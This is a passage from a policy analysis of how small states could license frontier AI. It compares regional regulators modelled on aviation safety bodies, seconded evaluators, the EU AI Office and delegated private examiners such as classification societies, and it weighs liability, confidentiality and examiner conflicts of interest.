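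The most concrete UN-backed step so far is a network of training and research centres, which opened on 5 July 2026 with nearly 30 centres and organizations in 19 countries. Its members include institutions from Cambodia, Ethiopia, Guinea and Senegal, and JKUAT, a Kenyan university, is a founding member. The network could train future regulators, although its stated purpose is wider cooperation on AI skills.

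Poorer states worry that donors will set the agenda. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, represents China in the network described in its *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). The centre reports that it led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of the operating rules, and worked to build Chinese expertise into the network's design. In Kenya, foreign grants and multinational companies already provide most of the money for AI research, according to the International Science Council (2026). A regulator that depended on the same sources could find it awkward to refuse a licence to a company from a donor's country.

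Countries reduced this problem in aviation by agreeing on the standards first. Trainers from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States could all work on the Kyrgyz project because ICAO had already defined what an inspector should check. Airbus could pay for workshops with less risk that it would rewrite the rules for its own benefit. AI has no settled standards, so Chinese, American or British trainers would teach their own country's methods, and the recipient would have little basis for comparing them.

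Guterres's proposal includes some protection against favouritism by making it easier to see. Recipient countries would sit with donors on the fund's steering committee, independent panels would assess projects, and the fund would publish its contributions and decisions. These rules would work better if the treaty's parties wrote the licensing criteria before the fund paid out any money, and if no single donor paid for most of any regulator's training.

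### The network of evaluation institutes

The states with the most skill in testing models cooperate through a smaller group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States launched it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it to stress the science of measurement, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

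The AI safety network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (2026). Kenya is the only African member and the only one that isn't rich, and no member is from Latin America. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that the president's special envoy for technology represented Kenya at the launch. Kenya still has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019, so membership gives it a place among the evaluators but no power over developers.

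The network's work is valuable to a regulator that already has technical staff. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* sets out the network's agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, in which software rather than a person runs the tests. AI trainers lack a common standard like the one aviation trainers had, and such guidance could grow into one. To resemble ICAO's system, the network would also need somebody to audit members' regulators and money to fix the faults.

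Expanding it in that direction would meet political resistance. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States could still share testing methods with poorer countries, but it would be unlikely to support audits of national regulators or a treaty requiring them.

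### Lending experts to a new authority

Trager and colleagues propose a faster form of help, in which an international AI organization would second experts to states that ask for them. A seconded expert works temporarily at another institution, usually while keeping their original job. The organization would also mobilize help from other countries and help build the regulatory system. Trager and colleagues cite the Kyrgyz project as a precedent. Separately, they want leading national regulators to exchange technical experts with new regulators and to decide what technical information they can safely share.

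In a small state's licensing authority, a skilled evaluator seconded from abroad could review a developer's test plan while a local official learned the work and held the legal power to sign the decision. This would suit a state that expected its first application before it could train a team. Seconding evaluators from more than one country would also help the state question what donors taught.

Lending AI evaluators would be harder than lending aviation inspectors. Few governments employ many AI evaluators, and a British or Korean institute that sent three abroad might delay its own tests. Visiting evaluators would also see a developer's confidential files, which the developer's home government might not want foreign officials to read. Trager and colleagues point to how the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, protected national intelligence. Its staff signed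 nondisclosure agreements, only a few could see the material, and the agency punished breaches.

Those precautions would not persuade every government. Trager and colleagues expect states with leading developers to withhold some knowledge even when sharing it would serve the public, and they suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it. A new regulator could then enforce a rule it had no way to check. This would protect the secret but weaken the argument that national regulators give smaller states a real say.

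Much of the work does not depend on such secrets. Trager and colleagues think that evaluators can test whether a model gives instructions for terrorism with little proprietary knowledge of how the developer built it. A seconded expert could first teach those tests and how to handle incident reports and data-centre records, and leave the most sensitive assessments to a regulator with access to the developer's methods.

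## The case for a shared regional regulator

A newly trained evaluator gets little practice in a state that receives one application every few years, and visiting experts stay only temporarily. Several states could solve both problems by employing one team together, an arrangement called pooled oversight. Many states already share the work of overseeing airlines, airports and aviation staff in this way, through regional safety oversight organizations (RSOOs). According to ICAO's *Proposed Global Strategy and Action Plan* (2017), there were seventeen RSOOs that year.

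The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) promotes regional safety oversight organizations because its audits kept finding states short of money and qualified people. Part B of its *Safety Oversight Manual* gives this shortage as the most common reason that states fail to oversee aviation properly. The manual adds that some countries have too little aviation to keep a specialist busy. Most would have even less frontier AI to oversee.

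### What states gain by pooling

Suppose that six neighbouring states each have a one-in-four chance of receiving an application in any year, and that each application occupies eight specialists for the whole year. Acting alone, the states need 48 specialists in total, and each team has no application in three years out of four. A shared body with 24 specialists could handle three applications at once. If applications arrive independently, that would be enough in about 96 years out of 100. These numbers are invented, and the saving depends heavily on applications being spread across the six states.

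The shared team would also learn faster, because it would review three applications every two years, while a national team would review one every four. An evaluator who has read several developers' test plans is more likely to notice when a new one leaves out a test the others included. The states would also need to build only one set of test suites and secure computers.

A regional body is also harder for one government or company to pressure. A minister who wants a data centre can cut a national regulator's budget or replace its director, but would need other governments' support to do the same to a regional one. A developer's threat to move to a neighbouring country is weaker if the same regulator would judge its application there. ICAO tells states to write a regional body's independence into its founding agreement, so that technical staff take instructions from nobody outside the organization.

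Pooling also has drawbacks. If a regional regulator misjudges a dangerous model, the mistake affects every member, whereas one of six national regulators might have objected. A thief who broke into its network would find every developer's files in one place, although six states could probably protect one shared network better than six separate ones. The main difficulty is getting governments to give up enough control for the regulator to be useful.

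### How governments build an RSOO

ICAO advises governments to use its audits to work out what they lack, then sign a memorandum committing them to a plan. They also have to choose a legal form. A memorandum of cooperation is quick to sign but is seldom binding. A treaty can give the organization legal personality, which lets it sign contracts, collect fees and accept powers from its members in its own name, but treaties take years to negotiate and ratify. Pacific governments decided in 1998 to create the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), and its treaty entered into force in 2005, after five of its ten members ratified it.

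States that belong to an economic community can save time by attaching the agreement to the community's treaty. The East African Community signed the protocol for its aviation safety agency, CASSOA, in 2007, and the agency started work within two months, while members were still ratifying the protocol. The same approach may work for AI. Schwab and colleagues report that researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, argue that global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

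The heads of the members' aviation authorities normally form the governing body of a regional safety oversight organisation (RSOO). They have one vote each, appoint the director and set the budget. ICAO suggests a small permanent office with an administrator, a lawyer and a few technical coordinators, because staff are usually the largest expense. Most inspectors can stay on their own governments' payrolls and work for the RSOO when needed. The host state pays for their travel and allowances, and should give them the same legal authority, credentials and liability protection as its own inspectors. An AI evaluator from one member state would need the same arrangement before entering a data centre in another.

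ICAO divides the costs into two kinds. Common services, such as drafting rules and keeping a trained staff, benefit every member, so the members pay for them through contributions, which can be equal or can be larger for states with more aviation. Specific services, such as certifying an airline, benefit the applicant, so the applicant should pay the full cost. ICAO warns that if fees fall short, some members will pay for work done for others.

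Members of a regional safety oversight organisation (RSOO) do not always pay on time. ICAO therefore suggests that each state deposit a year's contribution in an account held by a third party, and stop receiving services if the account is empty. It treats grants and loans, including money from its own safety fund, as a last resort because they are temporary. If contributions and fees are not enough, an RSOO can add a small charge to passengers' tickets. The closest equivalent for AI would be a levy on computing power sold by licensed data centres.

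States remain responsible for safety under international law even when they belong to a well-funded RSOO. They can delegate tasks to it, but ICAO insists that each state keep enough expertise to supervise how the RSOO carries them out.

### Three levels of power

ICAO sorted the work of regional bodies into three levels in the 2017 plan. Radu's (2017) slides on the plan add the legal basis each level requires. The last column gives the AI licensing equivalent of each level.

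| Level | Legal basis | What a regional AI body would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice and coordination | No formal delegation | Draft common criteria, train evaluators and advise on test plans |
| 2. Operational assistance | Binding agreement with one or more states | Test models and inspect data centres, while the host state decides on the licence |
| 3. Certifying agency | Formal, legally binding delegation | Grant, refuse and withdraw licences on members' behalf |

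ICAO's cooperative projects, known as COSCAPs, are the least formal kind of RSOO. A COSCAP brings neighbouring states together to share expert advice and sometimes inspections. It has no legal personality, so it cannot make agreements with funders in its own name and relies on ICAO to prepare staff contracts and open bank accounts. Governments can set one up quickly and leave it almost as easily. A similar AI project, run by an international organization, could help states draft their laws but would have no authority over developers.

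In 2001, members of the Caribbean Community set up an informal regional aviation safety system under a memorandum of cooperation. In 2008 they replaced it with the Caribbean Aviation Safety and Security Oversight System (CASSOS), which has full legal personality. Its founding agreement took effect once four states had signed. In an organization of this kind, members align their national laws with a common model and share technical staff. Each government still issues and withdraws its own certificates unless it has expressly delegated that power.

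The European Union went further with its aviation safety agency, EASA. European authorities had cooperated since 1990 through the Joint Aviation Authorities, which had no legal powers. In 2002 the EU's Parliament and Council created EASA by regulation, so its members work under one set of binding rules instead of similar national ones. EASA certifies new aircraft designs for the whole EU. National authorities still certify most airlines and license most pilots, so even a regional agency this strong leaves much of the everyday work to its members.

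EASA charges certificate applicants and receives money from the EU budget, so it does not have to collect a separate contribution from each EU government. Other regions would find this hard to copy because the EU already had a legislature that could make binding law, a court that could settle disputes and a common budget when it created the agency. States without those institutions could reach the second level by agreement, but would have to build much of the legal framework before a regional body could issue licences.

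### ICAO's attempt to certify the certifiers

A government that relies on a regional body needs to know whether the body is competent. In March 2017, ministers and officials from 48 states met in Swaziland, now Eswatini, and supported a Global Aviation Safety Oversight System (GASOS) to determine this. ICAO would assess any organization that volunteered, whether an RSOO or a national authority that worked for other states, and list the tasks it could do well. An organization seeking recognition as a certifying agency would have to undergo the kind of audit ICAO uses for states.

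An AI treaty could recognize regional bodies for individual tasks. ICAO's *The Global Aviation Safety Oversight System (GASOS)* (2018) required an organization to meet all the criteria for each function it wanted listed, and ICAO would keep monitoring it afterwards. If a regional body were recognized for testing models' cyberattack skills but not their ability to help with biological weapons, for example, a state could send it only the cyber work.

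ICAO piloted its criteria with one RSOO in 2018. According to ICAO's *Implementation Support*, it derived the criteria from questions its auditors already asked governments, and tested them on airworthiness, aircraft operations, air navigation services and the management of the organization itself. A pilot with a single volunteer could help show whether the criteria were workable, but not how the system would treat a weak organization that its members wanted to protect.

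Governments then limited the plan. An international conference in October 2018 agreed that ICAO should present GASOS to its Assembly, where all its members vote, only if it had first dealt with concerns about liability, governance and costs (ICAO). In 2019 ICAO's Council, its smaller governing body, approved using the system to provide advice and operational assistance but not to certify agencies, according to ICAO's account of that year's work.

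In a paper for the Assembly that August, *Initial Implementation of the Global Aviation Safety Oversight System (GASOS)*, the United States supported the two approved levels but wanted ICAO to resolve every legal and liability question before considering the third. It said that ICAO had not acted on its own legal advisers' recommendations for further study, and that the cost-benefit analysis, though positive, rested on too little data. It also objected to letting the same people assess both an RSOO and its member states, because of the conflict of interest.

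ICAO later renamed the system the RSOO and RAIO Assessment Programme, or RRAP. (An RAIO is a regional organization that investigates accidents.) According to ICAO, the programme remains voluntary, and ICAO now scores each organization's ability to perform particular functions. PASO (2025) reports that it has expanded its quality controls under the programme.

The programme survived, but governments let ICAO assess only bodies that advise and assist. They postponed a decision on assessing bodies that issue certificates, the level that matters most for licensing. Negotiators of an AI treaty should expect the same reluctance, since a licence for a frontier model would involve more money and more secrets than most aviation certificates.

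### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has already pooled the supervision of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, the European Commission alone enforces the rules for companies that develop these models, and it assigns the work to its AI Office. A French regulator cannot bring its own case against Mistral under those rules, but it can ask the Commission to act. National authorities supervise most products built with AI, while the AI Office supervises those whose maker also developed the underlying model.

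The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents from a developer, and can test the model if the documents are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model and its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

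Small member states benefit most from this arrangement. The AI Office evaluates frontier models for all 27 members, so Malta does not need its own team to do it. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a dangerous model, and national authorities can ask the same experts for help with their own enforcement.

The AI Office cannot license AI models or data centres. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the computing threshold, but needs no approval. To turn the Office into a regional licensing authority, the EU would have to forbid unapproved training and release, set deadlines for decisions, and give the Office inspectors who could check a data centre's records. Each change would need new legislation, but the EU would not have to create a new institution.

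The Office also still faces political pressure. It belongs to the Commission, which funds AI computing centres and wants European AI companies to grow, so it has some of the same conflict of interest as a national ministry. Schwab and colleagues report Leicht's view that repeated delays have weakened the AI Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. A single European company probably has less influence over the Commission than over its home government, but the United States can put pressure on the whole EU at once.

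Other regions would also lack the EU's large market, which gives developers a reason to comply. Researchers disagree about how far even the EU's influence reaches. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and provide fuller paperwork only in Europe, and another that the EU's voluntary code of practice includes safety measures in the model itself, which are expensive to vary between markets. A regional body in East Africa or Central America would have less influence over a developer whose only business there is sales, and would depend more on its control over data centres.

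### A regional licensing body for AI

Six neighbouring states that belong to an economic community and have joined a licensing treaty could, for example, create a regional AI authority with its own legal personality through a protocol to the community's founding agreement. Each state would pass the same licensing law and keep a small national office with a lawyer, an inspector and someone trained well enough to question the authority's reports.

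A developer that wanted to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in one of these states would send its plan to the regional authority. The authority's evaluators, some of them seconded from the other five states, would study the plan, inspect the data centre and later test the finished model. They would send the host state a finding with reasons. The host state's national office would issue or refuse the licence, and the state's courts would hear any appeal.

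The six laws could let a host refuse a developer that the authority had approved, but not license one that the authority had rejected. The rule would restrict only approvals because a wrong approval can harm every member, while a wrong refusal mostly harms the host. Governments might accept this rule more readily than a body that issued licences itself, because each would still sign its own licences and remain legally answerable for them. But it would take away the host's power to approve a dangerous project, which is the power that matters most to the other five states.

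Competition for data centres is the best reason for a shared regional regulator and also the biggest threat to it. Suppose that a training project would bring its host $100 million, and that the risk of an accident amounts to an expected loss of $30 million for each of the region's six states, including the host. The host would gain $70 million and approve the project. The region's expected losses would total $180 million, so a regulator that counted every state's losses would refuse it. Nobody can estimate such risks this precisely, but a host will tend to undervalue harm to its neighbours whatever the figures.

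Member states would still have an incentive to approve weak applications to attract investment. A government hoping for the next data centre might support its neighbour's weak application in return for a favour later. The founding agreement could make such deals harder by letting the governing board set the budget and criteria but not vote on individual applications. Evaluators seconded from rival states might also judge a project too harshly or tell an investment agency at home about the developer's plans. Using teams drawn from several states and penalising leaks would reduce these risks but not remove them.

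A state could also delay passing the common law while its neighbours applied it, and attract developers in the meantime. The protocol could prevent this by taking effect on the same day for all six, or by barring any member from hosting a large training run until its law was in place. The six could not stop a developer from leaving the region by agreement among themselves, because that depends on whether the treaty's other parties apply the same criteria.

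Sharing the cost is harder if one state hosts every applicant. Suppose the authority costs $12 million a year, with $8 million for standing staff and equipment and $4 million for work on particular applications. One state hosts all the applicants and 90 percent of the region's advanced chips, and the other five have 2 percent each. The table shows what each state would pay in millions of dollars.

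| Way of sharing the cost | Host state | Each of the other five | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal shares of everything | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Applicants pay for their own assessments, six equal shares of the rest | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| As above, but members pay half the rest equally and half by number of chips | 4.27 | 0.75 | 4.00 |

Equal shares would make the other five states pay $10 million a year to regulate their neighbour's industry, and their parliaments would probably object. The last method follows ICAO's advice to charge applicants for their own assessments and members according to their activity. For $0.75 million a year, each of the five would get a check on a project that could harm it, and its seconded evaluators would gain experience they could not get at home.

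But under that method the host state and its developers would provide about 69 percent of the authority's money. By threatening to withhold it, they could undo the independence that was a main reason for pooling. Deposits paid a year in advance, fees that applicants owe whatever the decision, and one vote for each member would help. The host could still leave, and the other five members would then lose their say over its projects. It would also be the member best able to run a regulator alone, because it would have seen the most applications and paid most of the bills.

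The EU avoids much of this problem because its common budget pays for the AI Office, and a member's contribution does not depend on how many AI developers it hosts. Most other regional communities have no comparable budget. East Africa, for example, has a community treaty and a working aviation agency to build on, but Kenya is the member most likely to host a large AI data centre and would probably both benefit most and pay most. A regional authority would be more stable if at least two or three members expected licence applications, because one member's departure would then not take away all the work.

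## The case for handing the technical work to an outside examiner

A state that has no neighbours willing to share a regulator and no time to train its own can have another state, an international body or a private examiner do the technical work of examining a developer. Under this arrangement, called delegated oversight, the host state remains responsible for the work and keeps its statute, its courts and its power to refuse a licence. It gains people who can judge the evidence, the resource small states have most trouble finding. Their findings are also useful across borders, because a test of whether a model helps an amateur make a nerve agent should give much the same result whichever government employs the tester.

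### Monitoring as an international service

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that any state could ask to monitor the firms on its territory. If the mid-sized state with an application for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP made such a request, the organization's staff would do the technical assessment and inspection and send the state their findings. The state's own officials would grant or refuse the licence and punish any breach of its conditions.

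The host state would avoid the cost of setting up a technical agency, retraining it whenever the standards changed, and protecting developers' files against theft. It could also join the regime sooner. The examiner's staff, like those of a regional regulator, would get steadier practice than the officials of any one state.

An outside monitor may also be more convincing than a national one. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, who ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and compared its inspections to those of a lift company. He observed that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might carry less weight. A government that has tried to attract a data centre is in much the same position as that owner. Other states would have more reason to trust its licences if the same staff applied the same criteria in every country.

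Under jurisdictional certification, an international body certifies that a state regulates adequately, instead of certifying each firm. If the body's own staff had done the state's monitoring, it would be assessing its own work. Trager and colleagues suggest that certifying states that rely on the body's staff might cost less, but a cheaper check is also less likely to catch the monitors' mistakes. The United States made a similar complaint about ICAO's plan to assess both regional bodies and their member states. Giving the two jobs to separate staff would help, but both groups would still answer to the same governing board, so a review by regulators from other countries would help more.

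Trager and colleagues also consider making this monitoring a condition of trade in AI products and chips for some states, which they expect to be controversial. This would extend monitoring to governments that would never ask for it, but it would no longer be a voluntary service.

### Moving a duty to another state

Aviation law allows one state to take over another's duties altogether. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded ICAO, makes the state that registers an aircraft responsible for certifying that it is airworthy and for licensing its crew. This works badly when an airline leases an aircraft from abroad, because the aircraft may seldom visit the country where it is registered.

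ICAO's members adopted Article 83 bis in 1980 to deal with this, and it took effect in 1997. The state of registry can agree to transfer some or all of these duties to the state where the airline is based. Other parties to the article must recognize the transfer once the two states have registered their agreement with ICAO or notified those parties directly. The state of registry is then no longer responsible for the duties it transferred, so Article 83 bis goes further than delegated oversight.

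A close parallel arises in AI when a developer is based in one country and trains its model in another, which makes both countries host states. A treaty could let the state with the data centre transfer the job of assessing the model to the developer's home state, which is more likely to have evaluators and can more easily reach the developer's engineers and records. If a South Korean developer trained a model in the UAE, for example, Korean officials could assess the model while Emirati officials checked the data centre, which they have the right to enter.

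Handing the technical work to a developer's home state only helps if that state is willing to license. While the US government opposes licensing, it could not take over this work for American developers, who would probably account for many of the applications abroad.

Cooperation can also end abruptly. Bermuda and Russia used Article 83 bis to divide the duties for hundreds of aircraft that Russian airlines flew on Bermuda's register, and Bermuda kept responsibility for airworthiness. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions cut off the exchanges Bermuda needed for its oversight. Its aviation authority said it could no longer be confident the aircraft were airworthy, and suspended their certificates. A state that relied on a foreign AI regulator would need its own copies of the files and a rule suspending the licence if nobody was left to monitor the model.

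### Private surveyors in shipping

The state whose flag a ship flies must ensure that the ship meets international safety and pollution rules. Most flag states authorize private classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, DNV and Bureau Veritas, to do much of this work. These societies write technical rules for hulls and machinery and keep surveyors in ports around the world, so Liberia and the Marshall Islands can run two of the world's largest ship registers without employing many surveyors themselves. This arrangement is the best evidence that a small state can meet demanding technical obligations through private examiners.

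The flag state's agreement with a society lists the surveys the society may carry out and the certificates it may issue. The shipowner hires and pays the society, whose surveyors inspect the ship at fixed intervals and can withhold a certificate until the owner repairs a defect. The main treaty on safety at sea, SOLAS, allows a flag state to entrust surveys to a society but requires the state to "fully guarantee" that the surveys are complete and efficient. Since 2015, an international code has set minimum requirements for the societies and for how flag states supervise them.

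Port inspectors provide another check by boarding foreign ships, detaining dangerous ones, and publishing figures on the societies that certified them. A flag state that can't judge a society's engineering can at least look up its record. Governments can't detain an AI model at a port, but any government can test a model it can reach online and publish the results.

The societies have an advantage over AI examiners because they work from detailed rules they have revised over generations, and because they inspect so many ships that a poor surveyor's mistakes eventually become visible.

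### The audit laws of Illinois and California

Two American states passed laws on private AI examiners in 2026. Illinois became the first to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

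The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer pays the auditor but cannot tie the fee to the result. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed Act, describes the same conditions.

The auditor's job is narrower than a licensing examiner's would be. They check whether the developer has complied with the Act, which mostly means publishing and following a safety framework that the developer designed itself. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance without forming a view on whether the model was dangerous.

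A licensing authority would also need the full report before making its decision, but the report goes to the developer, which then publishes a redacted copy and sends that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 30 days. No state body has an explicit right to see the full version, as DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

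California has started by regulating the examiners. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that can assess the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending these organizations that account for conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses. A companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from selling the AI audits it covers from January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

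| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Large frontier developers must, every year from 2028 | No |
| Who vets the auditor? | The developer, under conditions set in the Act | The state, through designation and a register |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | The party under assessment may pay, whatever the result |
| What does the state receive? | A redacted copy of each audit report | Yearly reports from designated organizations on their methods and on changes in their funding |

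*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of SB 813's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents the bill as a voluntary framework. BSA, a software industry group, told the state in August 2026 that the scheme was premature because California had no general requirement for companies to have their AI audited. The objection has some force in California, where designated organizations may find few customers. But designating examiners before requiring audits makes more sense for a state about to join a licensing treaty. If the state waited until the first application arrived to decide which examiners were competent, the developer would probably choose one for it.

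### A treaty built on public testers

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contains the most developed plan for combining public and private examiners. After reviewing earlier proposals, it recommends a "conditional" treaty that would allow development above a computing threshold to continue only while its risks remained acceptable. AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold.

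Each developer above the threshold would face audits of its models, information security and risk management. Public institutes would test the models during development, at intervals the institutes approved and with some access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could do the other two audits, which are better established in other dangerous industries and less likely to expose sensitive information.

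The division of work draws on research by Merlin Stein and others, who favour private auditors where there are many audits to do and little risk or secrecy is involved. A private firm might run standard question-and-answer tests. Stein and colleagues would have public employees with security clearances run the tests for the gravest risks, and those tests may need deeper access to the model.

A host state without an institute would depend on mutual recognition, under which each party accepts the others' test results. Scholefield and colleagues explain that states with institutes would need it too, because an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. A British team, for example, might have to accept an American team's findings on an American model. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss regional institutes for states that lack the expertise to audit. Britain and the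 United States have already tested models jointly, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the developers cooperated voluntarily.

The proposal is less clear about who would stop a dangerous project. Its abstract gives the network of institutes authority to pause development, while its detailed provisions make the states responsible for enforcing a pause. The second version is easier to put into practice because states already have police and courts. But a host state might then have to halt a billion-dollar project based on a finding its own officials could not have made.

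### What the host state still has to do

Before an examiner arrives, the host state needs a law that lets the examiner into data centres and requires developers to answer its questions. The law should also name the examiner or specify how the government will appoint one, protect the files the examiner collects, and allow its findings as evidence in an appeal. International staff will probably also ask for immunity from lawsuits.

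The state, rather than the applicant, should choose the examiner. It can appoint one examiner for the model and another for the data centre's records. The contract should set deadlines, give the state a copy of the evidence, and let it end the arrangement without losing the files.

The state then has to make a decision that test results alone cannot settle. Britain's institute stated in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues note that just rewording the questions can change a model's score. Suppose an examiner tries 1,000 ways of getting forbidden instructions out of a model, and its safeguards block 97 percent of them, so thirty succeed. The examiner can describe how serious those thirty answers were, but somebody with public authority has to decide whether that result is acceptable.

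Interpreting a bad result is difficult too. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, while a model that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice build a weapon. He recommends tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could do the dangerous task with the model's help. Such a trial would suit a state with few experts because a minister could understand the result, but it would be slow and would have to be designed to run safely.

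More precise criteria would leave less to the official's discretion. If the treaty fixed the test and set a limit on how many attempts could succeed, a small state could compare the result with the limit. No such limits exist yet, so the host still has to use judgment when it signs. It also has to enforce the licence's conditions afterwards.

### Who is responsible when the examiner errs

Suppose an examiner overlooks a flaw, the host grants a licence, and criminals use the model to shut down hospitals in a neighbouring country. Other governments would hold the host responsible if it had breached its treaty duties, and its contract with the examiner would not excuse it. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state answers for a private body that its law empowers to exercise public authority, even if the body exceeds its instructions. A firm that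 only tests models and reports the results may fall outside that rule, but the host would still answer for its own decision to issue the licence.

Under the same articles, the acts of officials lent by another state count as the host's if the officials exercise the host's authority under its direction. A transfer modelled on Article 83 bis would instead move the duty itself to the other state. An international organization can be responsible for its own wrongful acts, but it usually has immunity in national courts, so the hospitals would struggle to sue it.

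Victims have had mixed success in holding private examiners liable. The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999 after the Italian classification society RINA had certified it. In 2012 France's highest court upheld RINA's criminal conviction and held it liable for damage. The tanker *Prestige*, which the American Bureau of Shipping had certified, sank off Spain in 2002. Spain sued the society in New York and lost on appeal in 2012 because the court found too little evidence that the society had acted recklessly.

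A licensing treaty could settle these questions in advance. The host state could stay responsible to other states and, by contract, require the examiner to pay for its own negligence and carry insurance. The developer should also remain liable, or it could treat a favourable report as permission to be careless. Under California's SB 813, a completed audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but does not decide the case.

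None of this guarantees that victims would be paid. An examiner's insurance would fall far short of covering a catastrophe, and a poor host state might have little money to compensate them. Legal responsibility would mainly give the host a reason to choose its examiner carefully.

### Secrets in more hands

Each outside examiner adds a way for a developer's methods to leak, through the examiner's staff or files. Trager and colleagues note that governments are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets. A private examiner carries a further risk, because it may work for several rival developers and its staff may later join one of them.

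Developers and their home governments could respond by refusing access, which would leave the host unable to license anything responsibly. This objection is stronger than it may appear, because the most revealing tests are also the most important for the gravest risks.

Examiners can do part of the work without learning much about a developer's methods. Trager and colleagues point out that a regulator can estimate how efficient a developer's algorithms are without seeing them. If one model reached a given score with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a later one reached it with 3 × 10²⁴, the second developer's methods are about ten times as efficient, and the regulator could lower its licensing threshold accordingly. The regulator would know that an improvement existed, which would itself interest competitors, but not how to reproduce it.

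Examiners can also work on the developer's premises. The Illinois bill would let developers restrict auditors' note-taking and forbid them to copy or remove materials. If a licensing authority accepted similar rules, an examiner who could not keep notes would find it harder to defend a refusal in court, and the official who signed the decision would be relying on evidence that nobody in the government had seen. The authority could ask for one of its own officials to read the file in the developer's offices, and for the developer to preserve a sealed copy that a judge could open.

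The IAEA's record is mildly encouraging. Trager and colleagues cite research that credits its confidentiality measures with persuading governments to share more intelligence. But governments chose to give the IAEA that information, whereas an AI examiner would ask developers for material they would rather keep private. If a home government will not let foreigners examine a model closely, the host would have to accept that government's own findings or refuse the licence. The host could still run simpler tests to check whether the home government had favoured its national company.

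### When the applicant pays

An examiner that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to approve that developer's model. If a developer pays $3 million a year and would go elsewhere for four years if its model failed, an honest failing report would cost the examiner $12 million. If the examiner's accreditation is worth $40 million, the threat of losing it outweighs that cost only when the chance of being caught approving a model that should have failed is above 30 percent (12/40).

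An examiner's financial dependence on the companies it examines is a worse problem in AI than in shipping. A classification society has thousands of clients and can lose one without much harm. There are so few frontier developers that an examiner might earn most of its income from two of them.

Illinois and California both forbid audit fees that depend on the result, but auditors can still hope for repeat business. The audit rules in the Illinois text don't limit how many years one auditor may serve the same developer. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they take part in its audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for twelve months after the audit, but the current version does not.

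A better arrangement is for the developer to pay the state and for the state to assign the examiner. The developer would still bear the cost, but it could no longer reward a lenient examiner with more work. In the example above, the examiner would lose nothing by reporting honestly, so even a small chance of being caught would deter leniency. The state could also rotate examiners and publish how often each one recommends refusal.

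This shifts the temptation to the government, which could assign the most accommodating firm on its list if it wants the data centre. Drawing examiners by lot from a list kept by the treaty body would solve this if the list were long enough, but there are few private testers, and several already work with the large developers.

### Checking an examiner without experts

The remaining objection is that a state that cannot evaluate a model also cannot judge whether an outside examiner has done it well. If so, delegation would only hide the state's lack of capacity.

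One reason to use an outside examiner is that checking technical work is easier than doing it. An official with no technical training can see whether a report covers every licensing criterion, whether the examiner has disclosed its other clients, and whether it asked for six weeks with the model and got five days. These checks would catch careless or compromised work, but not badly designed tests by a diligent examiner.

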